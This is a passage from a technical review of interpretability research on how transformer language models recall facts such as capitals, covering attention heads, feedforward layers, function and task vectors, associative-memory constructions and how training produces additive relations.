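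In GPT-2 Small, one head passes on the country together with some information about its capital. The state can therefore favour the right capital before the feedforward layer acts, which is necessary for a fixed vector to work. The head's behaviour also supports part of the copied-subject hypothesis, since a bare country name is sometimes enough. But in these cases, the weights of an attention head, not a late feedforward layer, link the country to its capital.

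The capital overtakes the country only in layer 10, and Lv and colleagues attribute this to the constant part of the feedforward output. In the plane spanned by the two words' unembedding vectors, the cosine between that part and the direction from country to capital was 0.946 in GPT-2 Small. It was only 0.661 in GPT-2 Medium, the model that Merullo and colleagues studied most closely, and 0.635 for products and developers in GPT-2 Small. A random direction in a plane would match or exceed these two lower cosines more than a quarter of the time. The transplant is therefore much better evidence than this cosine for a shared vector in GPT-2 Medium.

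Lv and colleagues also propose that the feedforward layer in layer 9 amplifies the output of head L9H8. Their regression supports this only weakly. L9H8 has the largest positive coefficient, but it is only 0.08, so the layer adds about 8% to the head's output. The layer has a much larger effect on another head, whose coefficient of −0.64 means that the layer cancels almost two thirds of that head's output.

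Rewording the prompt changed the lens output more than it changed the components involved. When Lv and colleagues changed "the capital of X is" to "X's capital is", the country's probability at layer 9 dropped from about 50% to 5%, and "located" became the top token in almost all prompts. Yet L9H8 and L10H0 still mattered, and the cosine in layer 10 was 0.944. A missing peak for the subject is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't using this mechanism. This is also a reason to doubt that the mechanism applies only to one-to-one relations.

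When the prompt included worked examples, another copying head became active in layer 8, and the country appeared one layer earlier. A different head in layer 8 attended to the capitals in the examples. Lv and colleagues suggest that this head helps the model recognise that the answer should be a capital.

### Relations carried from worked examples

A prompt can also convey a relation without naming it. After "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Poland:", a model has to infer from the pairs that it should give a capital. Two studies from October 2023 found that attention brings information about the relation to the final position in a form that researchers can transfer to other prompts.

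In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd and colleagues recorded each attention head's average output at the last token of many such prompts. They ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, such as "France: Tokyo", and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the correct prompts. In GPT-J, they kept the ten heads whose averages did most to restore the right answer. These heads are mainly in the early-middle layers and attend mostly to the answers in the examples. The sum of their average outputs is the function vector for the relation.

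Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, moved the whole state instead of selected head outputs. They gave the model worked examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum", and saved the state at the last token after a middle layer. They called this saved state the task vector. They ran the model on a new query without examples and replaced the state at the same layer with the task vector. The dummy query ensures that the task vector contains nothing about the new query.

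The two methods and the transplant by Merullo and colleagues compare as follows:

| | City vector | Function vector | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it comes from | One feedforward output, at layer 19 of 24 | Summed outputs of about ten attention heads | The whole state after a middle layer |
| Source prompts | One question about Poland | Many prompts with worked examples | Worked examples and a dummy query |
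| How it enters the new run | Replaces the last six feedforward outputs | Added once, about a third of the way up | Replaces the state at the same layer |
| Right capital in first place | 21.3% (GPT-2 Medium) | 83.2% (GPT-J) | 72% (GPT-J) |

The percentages are not directly comparable. Todd and colleagues counted only countries whose capitals GPT-J gives correctly after ten examples. Hendel and colleagues included all countries, and GPT-J scored 80% on these with ordinary examples. The contrast within GPT-J is still large, since the city vector had only a very weak effect in that model. GPT-J can apply a relation supplied as a vector if the vector arrives early enough.

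Both methods work on many relations. On prompts without examples, function vectors raised average accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Task vectors retained about 80% to 90% of normal accuracy over 18 tasks in seven models. When Hendel and colleagues gave LLaMA examples of one task but inserted the vector of another, the model performed the vector's task in 77% to 95% of cases.

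Unlike the late addition in GPT-2 Medium, a function vector must depend on later layers to respond to it and do the lookup. If it only raised the scores of capitals, it would have the same direct effect at whichever layer it entered, because the residual stream carries it to the end. Todd and colleagues found instead that its effect falls to nearly zero when it is added in the late layers. Function vectors also work for opposites, which no fixed shift in the scores can produce.

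The function vector for capitals seems to promote capitals as a class, since its highest-scoring tokens are "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris" when it is converted into scores over the vocabulary. Todd and colleagues tested whether these scores explain the vector's effect by building other vectors with nearly the same scores. The original vector reached 83.2% accuracy on capitals, compared with 58.1% for a vector matched on the top 100 tokens and 29.0% for one matched on the whole vocabulary. The scores therefore explain at most part of the effect.

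Function vectors also suggest that choosing the subject and applying the relation are partly separate operations. Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J lists of countries and used three vectors, for copying the last item, copying the first item and giving the capital of the first item. They computed

last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy

and added the result to a prompt without examples. GPT-J then gave the capital of the last country in 60% of cases. It managed only 32% with ten worked examples of that task, and 15% with a function vector taken directly from such examples. Not every relation worked this way. The same sum for French translation gave 6%.

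### Which heads matter, and whether one vector is enough

Two kinds of attention head could plausibly produce this ability. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, while function vector heads represent the relation. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two kinds in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters by replacing the outputs of chosen heads with each head's average output.

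Accuracy with ten worked examples fell much more when Yin and Steinhardt removed function-vector heads than when they removed induction heads. Removing induction heads had some effect, but some of those heads also carried function vectors. When they spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads in models above one billion parameters. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally. Induction heads mattered more for how much a model's predictions of ordinary text improve as the text gets longer. So whether the copying done by induction heads matters more than the relations carried by function-vector heads depends on the task.

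The function vector seems to be a sum over the examples. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) restricted the final position of Gemma-2-2B to attending to the query and one example at a time, and recorded the function vector each example produced. A weighted sum of these vectors matched the full function vector with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. Adding this sum to a prompt without examples had most of the full vector's effect on accuracy. When some examples fitted more than one rule, the heads gave more weight to the unambiguous ones.

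Dong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in theory by showing that task vectors in simplified transformers are weighted combinations of the examples. Because one vector acts like a single example, they also tried inserting several into prompts with examples, which consistently improved accuracy. One vector is probably enough for capitals because the model already stores which capital belongs to each country and only has to identify the relation. A mapping that the model has to learn from the prompt needs more information.

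The method doesn't carry over to every newer model. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), function vectors failed to make Gemma 3 models perform tasks without examples. Where they did work, they were effective mainly when taken from the colon just before an answer. The failure could come from how the study selected attention heads, so it doesn't show that Gemma 3 lacks such vectors.

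### Fitting the two accounts together

The two accounts mostly cover different steps. Geva and colleagues explain how information about a particular subject reaches the final position, and Merullo and colleagues describe what a feedforward layer then does with it. In GPT-2 Small, both steps occur in the same prompt. Attention head L9H8 supplies the country and some information about its capital in layer 9, and the feedforward layer in layer 10 makes the capital rank above the country.

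They conflict only over which component distinguishes Warsaw from Beijing. To settle this for a given model, one could read the state just before the feedforward layer that makes the switch and rank only the capitals. If "Warsaw" already ranks above the other capitals, earlier components have determined the answer and the layer only has to raise capitals above countries. If it doesn't, the layer's output must depend on the country, or later layers must determine the answer. The work on Pythia-2.8B supports the first outcome, since its feedforward layers raise many cities without raising the right one more than the others. The results on facts that change with the year support the second for some relations, because the feedforward layers there help determine which of two answers of the same kind the model gives.

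| Prompt | What attention does | What feedforward layers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is in the prompt, as with "brown" | Late heads copy it | The late ones are mostly dispensable | Layer removal in six models, and attention windows in Qwen3-8B |
| The answer is a changed form of a word in the prompt, as with "Brown" | Heads copy the word | Late layers change its form | Layer removal in six models, and the uppercase vector in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-J |
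| The answer is a stored fact about an enriched subject | Heads fetch the fact from the subject's state | Early layers enrich the subject, and late layers often raise a class of answers | Blocked attention in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and direct attribution in Pythia-2.8B |
| The answer is a capital, in GPT-2 Small | Heads pass on the country and some information about its capital | A late layer makes the capital overtake the country | Path patching and regression by Lv and colleagues |
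| The answer is a stored fact, but early layers have not enriched the subject | Heads copy the bare subject | Late layers apply the relation | Hypothesis of Merullo and colleagues, not tested directly |
| Worked examples convey the relation | Heads carry the relation to the final position | Later layers, together with attention, find the answer | Function vectors and task vectors in GPT-J, Llama and other models |

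## General rule or stored entry for each entity

Nothing in the word "Poland" implies that the capital is Warsaw rather than Kraków, so a model has to store that fact somewhere. The transplant experiment on GPT-2 Medium doesn't show where the model stores it.

A feedforward layer could answer a factual query by lookup or by rule. In a lookup, the weights store an answer for each pair of subject and relation, such as Poland and "capital of". A rule applies the same operation to every subject, and it works only if the subject's state already contains the answer in some form.

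### Why a rule needs stored facts

Suppose 4,096 subjects are paired at random with 4,096 different answers. There are 4,096! possible pairings, so recording one takes log₂(4,096!) bits, or about 43,000. Recording sixteen such relations takes about 690,000 bits. An operation such as "add this vector" uses the same numbers for every subject, so it can't contain all of this information. A model that answers every question correctly must store the information in its token embeddings, attention weights or feedforward weights.

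Many real relations are less random. Most English verbs form the past tense in the same way, and "Mexico City" is an easy guess for Mexico. But most capitals are close to the random case, so the question is which component stores the information that differs between Poland and China.

### Storing facts in a weight matrix

An associative memory is a matrix that returns a stored output when one multiplies it by the matching input. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, analyse such memories as a model of how transformers store facts. Give every country x a random vector e_x of length 1 and every capital y a random vector u_y, and let f(x) be the capital of x. The matrix is

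W = Σ u_f(x) e_xᵀ

Multiplying it by the vector for Poland gives

W e_Poland = u_Warsaw + Σ (e_x · e_Poland) u_f(x)

where the second sum covers all the other countries. The first term is the right answer and the rest is interference. The interference would vanish if all the country vectors were at right angles, but d dimensions have room for only d such vectors. Random vectors are nearly at right angles, with dot products of around 1/√d.

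When a d × d matrix stores N facts, the interference in a wrong answer's score is around √N/d, while the right answer scores about 1. With 1,024 dimensions and 10,000 facts, the interference is about 0.1, so the matrix can store many more facts than it has dimensions. Nichani and colleagues prove that the number of facts can grow in proportion to the number of parameters, d², apart from logarithmic factors, which arise because a larger set of wrong answers is more likely to include one with an unusually high score.

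The proof assumes that no two inputs share an answer. Some countries share an official language, which breaks this assumption, and the capacity of the matrix can then fall to about d. A feedforward layer can handle shared answers if it has enough neurons.

To handle several relations, attention can add the vectors for the subject and the relation, and a feedforward layer can map each sum to its answer. The layer then needs a number of parameters nearly proportional to the number of facts. Attention can also answer queries without the feedforward layer. To find the capital of Poland, it can add up all the answers about Poland and all the capitals, since only "Warsaw" is in both sums.

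This is the additive pattern that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia-2.8B, but here the attention weights contain an entry for every fact, so additive recall is compatible with lookup. In small trained models, Nichani and colleagues could also replace feedforward parameters with attention parameters and still keep accuracy near 100%.

### One neuron for each subject and answer

The lookup in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) is easier to follow because it has separate neurons for every pair of subject and answer. The input vector of the neuron for Poland and Warsaw is the sum of the vectors for "Poland" and "capital of", and its output vector is the vector for "Warsaw". All token vectors are at right angles to each other, and the activation function squares its input.

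In a question about the capital of Poland, this neuron matches both the subject and the relation, so its dot product is 2 and its activation is 2 squared, or 4. This gives "Warsaw" a score of 4. Any other answer gets 1 from a neuron that matches only "Poland" and 1 from a neuron that matches only "capital of", for a total of 2. Without the squaring, all the answers would tie at 2, so this lookup depends on the layer's nonlinearity.

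Huang and colleagues kept the lookup fixed and trained part of the attention layer on prompts with two worked examples and a new subject. Eight training prompts were often enough for high accuracy. A model can therefore learn a general skill from very few examples while a lookup supplies every answer, so success on new subjects is not evidence against a lookup.

### How compact a lookup can be

If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, a lookup from K inputs to V possible answers needs at least on the order of K log V parameters. Nichani and colleagues prove that feedforward layers can do this with on the order of K log¹² V parameters, which is a much looser bound. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) match the lower bound for some sets of answer vectors in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*.

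The layer in the newer construction converts each input into a short code for its answer, and a linear map expands the code into a full vector. A code of about log V numbers is enough, because a random projection to that many dimensions usually preserves which answer scores highest. In experiments, this layer needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the earlier construction. Ordinary trained layers needed about 20 times fewer than the newer construction, so neither construction fully explains how training stores facts in weights.

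Dugan and colleagues also inserted a ready-made lookup into a one-layer transformer that completes sentences about books and authors. When they replaced it with one containing different facts, the transformer gave the new facts with over 99% accuracy, which shows that the feedforward layer holds the facts in this model. The transformer's loss on other words rose by only about 3%.

But the design encouraged that outcome, because the lookup was already in place when the rest of the model learned to use it. The model for a simpler recall task also had its residual connections removed, so it could not use the mechanism proposed for GPT-2 Medium, in which a layer adds a vector to a state that already favours the answer.

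### The search for a table in Pythia-2.8B

Researchers have no such control over where a pretrained model stores facts. In *Fact Finding*, a 2023 series of posts, a Google DeepMind team tried to work out neuron by neuron how Pythia-2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. The data covered 1,500 athletes in baseball, basketball and American football.

The early feedforward layers recognise the full name and add the sport to the state at the name's last token, where a linear projection can easily read it. Five of these layers, extracted from the model, could do the task with 86% accuracy. However, the team couldn't trace the lookup to particular neurons or even to a single layer, and found no meaningful intermediate steps. Their best guess is that these layers act as a lookup table with no further structure to interpret.

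Failing to find structure is weak evidence that there is none, and the test was narrow, covering only three sports. Still, the result suggests how a model could combine both mechanisms, with early layers looking up facts about a name and later layers applying a simple operation to the state that contains those facts.

### Storing the facts in the subject's vector

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) studies a model in which the feedforward layer does not need to store any facts. Nichani and colleagues treat token embeddings as fixed random vectors, but in a real model training also changes the embeddings. Ravfogel and colleagues cite experiments from *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh and colleagues, 2025), in which learned embeddings reflected the structure of the facts, with related entities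 getting correlated vectors.

Ravfogel and colleagues analyse a construction in which a subject's vector has one block for each relation, and each block contains the code for that relation's answer. Every entry of a code is 1 or −1. For example, if the code for "Warsaw" is (1, −1) and the code for "Polish" is (−1, −1), then the vector for Poland, with a block for the capital followed by one for the language, is (1, −1, −1, −1).

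The relation in the question sets a number f for each block, which is 0 for the requested block and at least 2 for the others. For every entry v, the feedforward layer computes

ReLU(v − f) − ReLU(−v − f)

If f is 0, the result is v. If f is 2 or more, the result is 0, because v is only 1 or −1. For a question about the capital, the layer therefore returns (1, −1), the code for "Warsaw", and removes the code for "Polish". The same layer works for every country, and changing a fact requires changing the country's vector.

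Codes of 6 log₂ N entries are long enough to distinguish N answers. With R relations, the subject's vector needs 6R log₂ N entries, plus one that identifies the relation, so its dimension is O(R log N). Doubling the number of subjects adds only six entries per relation. The width of the feedforward layer also grows as R log N.

The total amount of storage doesn't shrink in the same way. The embedding table holds N subject vectors, which take on the order of N × R log N numbers, and Ravfogel and colleagues note that the total parameter count is similar to that of a lookup. The model still stores each fact, but their construction moves the facts from the feedforward layer to the embedding table, which has one entry for each subject.

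This arrangement is limited when questions are chained. After the layer selects "Texas" as the state that contains Dallas, it has the code for Texas but not the vector that contains facts about Texas. To answer a chain of k relations in one pass, the model needs either much larger subject vectors, with about Rᵏ blocks, or a feedforward layer wide enough to look up every fact. The model avoids this problem if it writes down the intermediate answer, because it can then fetch the vector for Texas from its embedding table.

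### An experiment with 4,096 subjects

To see whether training produces such a solution, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with 2 to 16 relations. As a control, they trained the same models with the input embeddings frozen at their random starting values.

With learned embeddings, 128 dimensions were enough to memorise all the facts for every number of relations. With frozen embeddings, 16 relations needed at least 512. The construction would need 1,153 dimensions for 16 relations, so trained models store the facts in far fewer dimensions.

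At 128 dimensions, the feedforward layer has about 131,000 weights. To hold all 690,000 bits, it would have to store more than five bits per weight, whereas earlier measurements of language models found about two bits per parameter. The layer therefore probably does not store all the facts on its own.

The two kinds of model also scale differently. With eight relations and between 128 and 32,768 subjects, the dimension needed grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects when the embeddings were learned. When the embeddings were frozen, it grew in proportion to the number of subjects if the feedforward width stayed fixed, and with the square root of that number if the width grew with the dimension. Both frozen results are consistent with a lookup whose capacity is proportional to its number of weights.

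Ravfogel and colleagues then tested where the model stored the facts. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from the subject's embedding to the answer's vector and applied it to subjects left out of the fit. The map almost always gave the right answer when the model had enough dimensions, but it did no better than chance when the embeddings were frozen. Editing the part of a state that encoded one answer changed the model's reply for that relation and left its replies for the other relations mostly unchanged.

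In the most direct test, the researchers assigned new random answers to every subject, used the linear maps to compute subject vectors that encode those answers, and left all other weights unchanged. The model answered a substantial share of the new questions correctly without retraining. In the control with frozen embeddings, accuracy was near chance. A feedforward layer that stored the original facts could not have produced the new answers, so this one must have learned a general way of selecting an answer. Dugan and colleagues, in contrast, introduced new facts together with a new feedforward layer.

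Models with too few dimensions made a characteristic kind of mistake. They often gave another fact about the right subject, as if a model answered "Polish" when asked for the capital of Poland:

| Input embeddings | Dimensions | Accuracy | Errors that are another fact about the subject | Median rank of the right answer on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 24 | 6% | 78% | 36 |
| Frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% | 124 |
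| Learned | 48 | 59% | 84% | 3 |
| Frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% | 7 |

Random guessing would produce this kind of error in only 0.37% of cases. The pattern is therefore much stronger with learned embeddings but not unique to them. A few such errors in a large model, like Pythia-2.8B ranking "Rome" third when asked for the country of the Colosseum, wouldn't be enough to identify the model's mechanism.

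### Selecting an answer and adding a fixed vector

Gated selection and a fixed vector are both general rules. With a fixed vector, the feedforward layer writes the same vector for Poland and China, whereas with gated selection it writes the code for "Warsaw" for Poland and the code for "Beijing" for China.

The transplant in GPT-2 Medium can distinguish a general rule from a stored entry for each entity. If the layer had selected the code for "Warsaw", moving its output into a prompt about China should have promoted "Warsaw". It promoted "Beijing" instead. This fits a shared vector better, so the rule for capitals in that model looks like addition.

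Addition can also work for capitals. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a model needs no feedforward layer if every pair of subject and relation has its own answer. If the vectors for the subject, relation and answer are (v, 0), (0, u) and (v, u), the first two add up to the third.

Addition fails when relations share answers, for the same reason that it fails for footballers whose clubs change over time. If Ann was born in London and works in Paris, while Ben was born in Paris and works in London, no fixed vectors for "born in" and "works in" can produce the right answers for both people. A gate can produce them because it selects the birthplace block or the workplace block of each person's vector. A model may therefore use addition for capitals and selection for facts about people.

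### Reading facts from the states of pretrained models

If large models work this way, a linear map should recover facts from a subject's state. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on five models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, with 4,610 people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. For each relation, they trained a map from the subject's state to the unembedding vector of the answer's first token, then tested it on other subjects.

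For facts about people, the right token ranked first in the whole vocabulary in 66% of cases for Qwen3-14B and 65% for Llama-3.1-8B. For films, the figures were 46% and 40%. On a separate set of facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, limited to those each model could answer correctly, the figures for three models were between 53% and 55%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 14% to 18%.

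Some of this success may not reflect stored facts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the map was right 86% of the time for the languages a person speaks but only 35% for the place of birth. A name is often a good clue to someone's language but not to their birthplace, so the map could predict many languages without using a stored fact about the individual.

The signal also appears at a different depth than in the one-layer models, where the embedding table contained the facts. In the pretrained models, the input embeddings carried some information, but the maps usually worked best in the second half of the network. For facts about people, the average reciprocal rank of the right token rose from 0.44 at the input to 0.69 at the best layer. This is consistent with the early layers enriching the subject's representation.

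Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational. They did not test whether changing the facts in a pretrained model's state makes its later layers return the new facts. The probes could also read facts from the subject's state if an early lookup had put them there, so the probes can't show whether later layers apply a rule.

### Neurons that respond to one relation

A general rule should depend on components that serve many subjects. Liu, Chen and colleagues (*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, 2025) looked for such components in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They counted each output of a feedforward layer's three matrices as a neuron, which gives 835,584 neurons in the smaller model. For each of 12 relations, they ranked the neurons by how well their average output over a prompt distinguished that relation from the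 others, and kept the top 3,000.

They then set the 3,000 neurons to zero and asked about 50 subjects that they had not used in the ranking. Accuracy fell for most relations, while switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. In the smaller model, switching off 50 neurons cut accuracy on which constellation a star belongs to from 80% to 50%. Accuracy on people's occupations was much more robust and was still about 20% after 50,000 neurons were switched off.

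Since the test subjects were new, these neurons must contribute something that many facts share. If they recognise the relation, the result would fit either a general rule or a stored entry for each entity, because a lookup also needs the relation. For example, the model can't find the entry for Poland and "capital of" without identifying that the question is about a capital. The neurons seem to respond to more than English wording, because switching them off also lowered accuracy in most of the other five languages tested.

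A further experiment gives some evidence that these neurons don't store a separate entry for each entity. In the smaller model, 103 answers across the 12 relations survived when 1,000 neurons were switched off but not when 3,000 were. If the additional 2,000 neurons stored those facts, switching off only those 2,000 should have removed them, but it affected only 25. The other 78 failed only when all 3,000 were off, as one would expect if many neurons add to a shared signal and an answer fails once it loses its lead over other answers.

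Liu and colleagues also found that the answers that survived were usually about facts that are more common in a large public text collection, though the difference was statistically significant only in the larger model. Common facts may have larger leads, so this result doesn't show which account is right either. The neurons also aren't exclusive to one relation. The sets for a person's mother and father shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, and switching off the neurons for one relation sometimes improved answers about another.

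### A test for large models

To separate a lookup from a rule, one would have to change the facts in a subject's state without changing its identity. Replacing the Texas features with California features in Claude 3.5 Haiku changed both, so a lookup could have produced "Sacramento" as well. A better test would adapt the replacement of facts from the one-layer models:

1. Choose several hundred subjects whose answers the model knows, and fit a linear map from their enriched states to the answers.
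2. Use the map to make each state encode a randomly chosen answer, such as "Nairobi" for Poland, with as little other change as possible.
3. Run the remaining layers with their original weights, and record both the answer and the feedforward outputs at the final position.

The possible mechanisms predict different results:

| Mechanism in the later layers | Answer for Poland | Late feedforward outputs |
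|---|---|---|
| Lookup by the subject's identity | Warsaw | Still favour "Warsaw" |
| Fixed vector | Nairobi | Nearly unchanged |
| Gated selection | Nairobi | Now favour "Nairobi" |

The edit should not change the model's answers about Poland's language and currency. If it does, it may have replaced the representation of Poland with that of Kenya, and a model that uses a stored entry for each entity would also pass the test. Random edits of the same size would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the state.

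If the answer changes to "Nairobi", one could repeat the run with each late feedforward output replaced by its average over all the capital questions. The model should still answer "Nairobi" if those layers add a fixed vector, but not if it depends on them to select the answer. Neither result would rule out a lookup in the early layers, because those layers run before the edit.

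## How training produces additive relations

Training adjusts a model's weights to raise the probability of the next token in its training text. This objective doesn't require the model to add vectors, since a lookup with a separate entry for every country could predict capitals equally well. If GPT-2 Medium adds much the same vector for Poland and China, either the training text or the training method must favour addition over a lookup.

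The method is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights by a small amount in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

### Why a constant shift can fit the text

The difference between two tokens' logits equals their log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose that in general text about Poland, "Poland" is ten times as likely as "Warsaw" to come next, while after "The capital of Poland is", "Warsaw" is 100 times as likely as "Poland". The words "capital of" then shift the log odds by ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If the ratios for China and Beijing are the same, so is the shift, and a model can produce both shifts by adding one vector.

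*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves that matching log odds of this kind favour linear representations, in which a concept corresponds to a direction. The log odds in real text won't match exactly, but the paper argues that gradient descent also favours linear representations. Many settings of the weights fit the same text, and gradient descent tends to reach only some of them. In a simplified part of the prediction problem, with the embeddings fixed, it encodes concepts linearly in the unembedding vectors. When it trains the embedding and unembedding vectors together, it also tends to align them.

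*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) studies linear models with fixed context vectors. In these models, gradient descent makes the difference in logits between any two tokens that can follow a context equal their log odds in the data. This result gives a general reason to expect models to represent relations as directions, but it doesn't cover deep transformers or predict which layer would add the vectors.

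### Learning a direction for each task

In *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the arithmetic found in GPT-2 Medium. They represent each task, such as naming capitals, by a unit vector a, and use a perpendicular unit vector b to tell the task's subjects apart. Apart from noise, a subject's vector is 0.1a + b or 0.1a − b, and the matching answer's vector is a + b or a − b.

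Let Poland and Warsaw have +b, and China and Beijing −b. Adding a to the vector for Poland gives 1.1a + b, which is close to the vector for Warsaw. The scores below are dot products with each token's vector after rescaling it to length 1:

| Token | Vector before rescaling | Score for Poland's vector | Score after adding a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 0.1a + b | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Warsaw | a + b | 0.78 | 1.48 |
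| China | 0.1a − b | −0.99 | −0.89 |
| Beijing | a − b | −0.64 | 0.07 |
| capital | a | 0.10 | 1.10 |

The model has one attention layer, which reads every token except the last, multiplies what it reads by a matrix W, and rescales the result to length 1. The residual connection then adds the last token, which is the subject. The output is therefore always the subject plus a vector, and training determines that vector.

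Bu and colleagues compare two kinds of training text. The first consists of questions or statements, such as "What is the capital of Japan?" or "The capital of Japan is Tokyo", which contain one word that names the task, several irrelevant words and the subject. The second consists of lists of word pairs, such as "Japan Tokyo France Paris China", which never name the task, so the model has to infer it.

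They prove that training on questions makes the attention output point almost entirely along a. The model can then reach an arbitrarily low error rate, even on lists of word pairs, which it never saw in training. The attention output from one prompt also works when added to another subject of the same task, as in the transplant from Poland to China. Training on word pairs instead makes the attention output a mixture of a and b, and the error rate stays above a constant.

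The mixture arises because the earlier pairs in a list contain other entities. In a finite training set, some of these entities happen to occur more often with particular final answers, and gradient descent fits the model to these chance correlations. For example, if the attention output is 0.6a + 0.8b, adding it to China's vector gives 0.7a − 0.2b, and the model outputs "capital" (score 0.70) instead of "Beijing" (0.64). This problem can't arise with a single question, which contains no other entity.

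Simulations with two tasks and vectors of 3,000 entries agreed with the theorem. Training on questions brought the test error to zero within 2,000 passes through the data, while training on word pairs left it at about 20% after 5,000. Training on prompts that contain several questions with their answers also left it at about 20%. In this model, the test error therefore depends on whether other entities come before the subject, not on whether the text is phrased as a question. The theorem doesn't cover mixtures of statements, questions and lists, such as web text.

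### What the proof takes for granted

The vectors for Poland and Warsaw share the direction b from the start, and training never changes them. The proof therefore explains how a model could learn the relation "capital of", but it assumes that the token vectors already store which capital belongs to which country. The shared direction also lets the trained model handle new subjects. If a new country's vector is 0.1a + c and its capital's is a + c, adding a to the country's vector gives approximately the capital's vector, whatever c is.

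Each task in the training data has two opposite subjects, whereas a real model has to tell some 200 capitals apart. All answers are single tokens, and every task direction is at right angles to every entity direction.

Even the addition is partly built in, since the model can use the subject only by adding it through the residual connection. Bu and colleagues call the trained matrix W an MLP, but it sits inside the attention layer, and the model has no separate nonlinear feedforward layer. So their theory can't explain why a feedforward layer supplies the vector in GPT-2 Medium. They say they don't offer a universal explanation, and that the real city vector doesn't exactly match the model's representation of "capital".

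They motivate their assumptions with plots of GPT-2 Medium's vectors at the 22nd layer. One pair shows countries and capitals, and another shows symbolic creatures and the places they come from. In both, the answers lie further along the task vector than the subjects do, and the subjects contain little of it. This matches their assumptions, but the plots reduce 1,024 dimensions to two or three. A subject plus the task vector can be near its answer in the plot but far from it in the dimensions left out.

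### Addition through attention

The model in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) learns its token vectors, so it also has to learn which entities belong together. The data contain two sets of made-up entities. Every pair of entities in the first set has a randomly chosen relation, and the second set copies these relations exactly. A special token f means "the counterpart of".

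Suppose the first set is countries and the second is capitals. The model learns how Poland relates to Germany and France, and that Warsaw relates to Berlin and Paris in the same ways. It also learns that Germany's counterpart is Berlin and France's is Paris. It should then infer that Poland's counterpart is Warsaw, even though that pair is missing from its training data. In the test for composition, the model must instead chain two relations it has learned into a combination it hasn't seen.

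A one-layer transformer with vectors of 128 entries first memorised the training facts, then learned to compose relations and finally completed the analogies. Minegishi and colleagues measured three things as the last ability appeared:

- The squared distance between the vectors of counterparts, summed over all pairs, fell before the model gave the right answers. They call this sum the Dirichlet energy.
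- The attention from f to the entity before it rose, also before performance improved.
- The cosine between the vector for f and the difference (answer minus source) rose together with performance. The answer's vector here comes from the unembedding, and the other two from the input embedding.

The cosine is the most direct evidence for addition. The distance is weaker evidence because it can be the same whether the gaps of two pairs point in the same direction or in opposite directions. It also depends on the overall length of the vectors, which changes during training.

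Attention and the residual connection perform this addition. The final position starts with the vector for f, which stands for the relation, and attention adds the source entity. In GPT-2 Medium, the state already represents the country when a feedforward layer adds the relation. Since the order of the terms doesn't change a sum, both methods can give the same result, and an additive relation need not come from a feedforward layer. But the small transformer does have a feedforward layer, and the three measurements don't rule out that it contributes.

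The test of analogy is also small. In the default setting, 20 entities form ten pairs of counterparts, and holding out 10% leaves only one pair to test in each of three runs. The ability appeared with 100 entities too, which makes a fluke less likely.

### Model size and training conditions

Composition improved steadily with model size, but analogy did not. Models with vectors of 64 entries almost never completed the analogies. Models with 128 or 256 entries were more likely to, but those with 512 were less likely again. Deeper models did worse under the default settings. The counterparts' vectors were aligned in the one-layer model but largely unaligned in a four-layer model. Changing the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, restored good performance in deeper models, so depth itself isn't the obstacle.

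The ability also depended on the training data. It never appeared with 100 relations, and with 1,000 it appeared but then faded as training continued, and the distance between counterparts grew again. It also failed to appear when Minegishi and colleagues held out 90% of the counterpart pairs or removed many of the relations between entities. A moderate penalty on large weights made it appear earlier, while a strong one prevented it.

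A model can therefore fit its training data perfectly without learning an additive solution, and can lose one after learning it. A larger model or longer training may not strengthen the mechanism seen in GPT-2 Medium. But the small model is trained repeatedly on the same few facts, whereas facts appear in many different contexts in a language model's training data, so language models may be less prone to this loss.

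### Signs of alignment in Gemma 2

Minegishi and colleagues then gave Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B prompts with two sets of numbered symbols that shared the same relations. The prompt matched one symbol with its counterpart and asked for the counterpart of another. In the later layers of both models, the distance between counterparts fell as the right answer's probability under the logit lens rose. Llama models showed the same trend, and so did Gemma-2-9B on 868 analogy questions in ordinary language.

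These readings show that related entities become closer, but the energy can't show that the model adds a fixed vector to get from one to the other. The result also depended on the prompt format. Gemma-2-2B gave the right answer a probability of 74% in the main prompt, but 9% when the markers around the numbers were removed. The researchers acknowledge that much of their evidence about the mechanism is correlational and leave targeted patching to future work.

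### When shared properties align vectors

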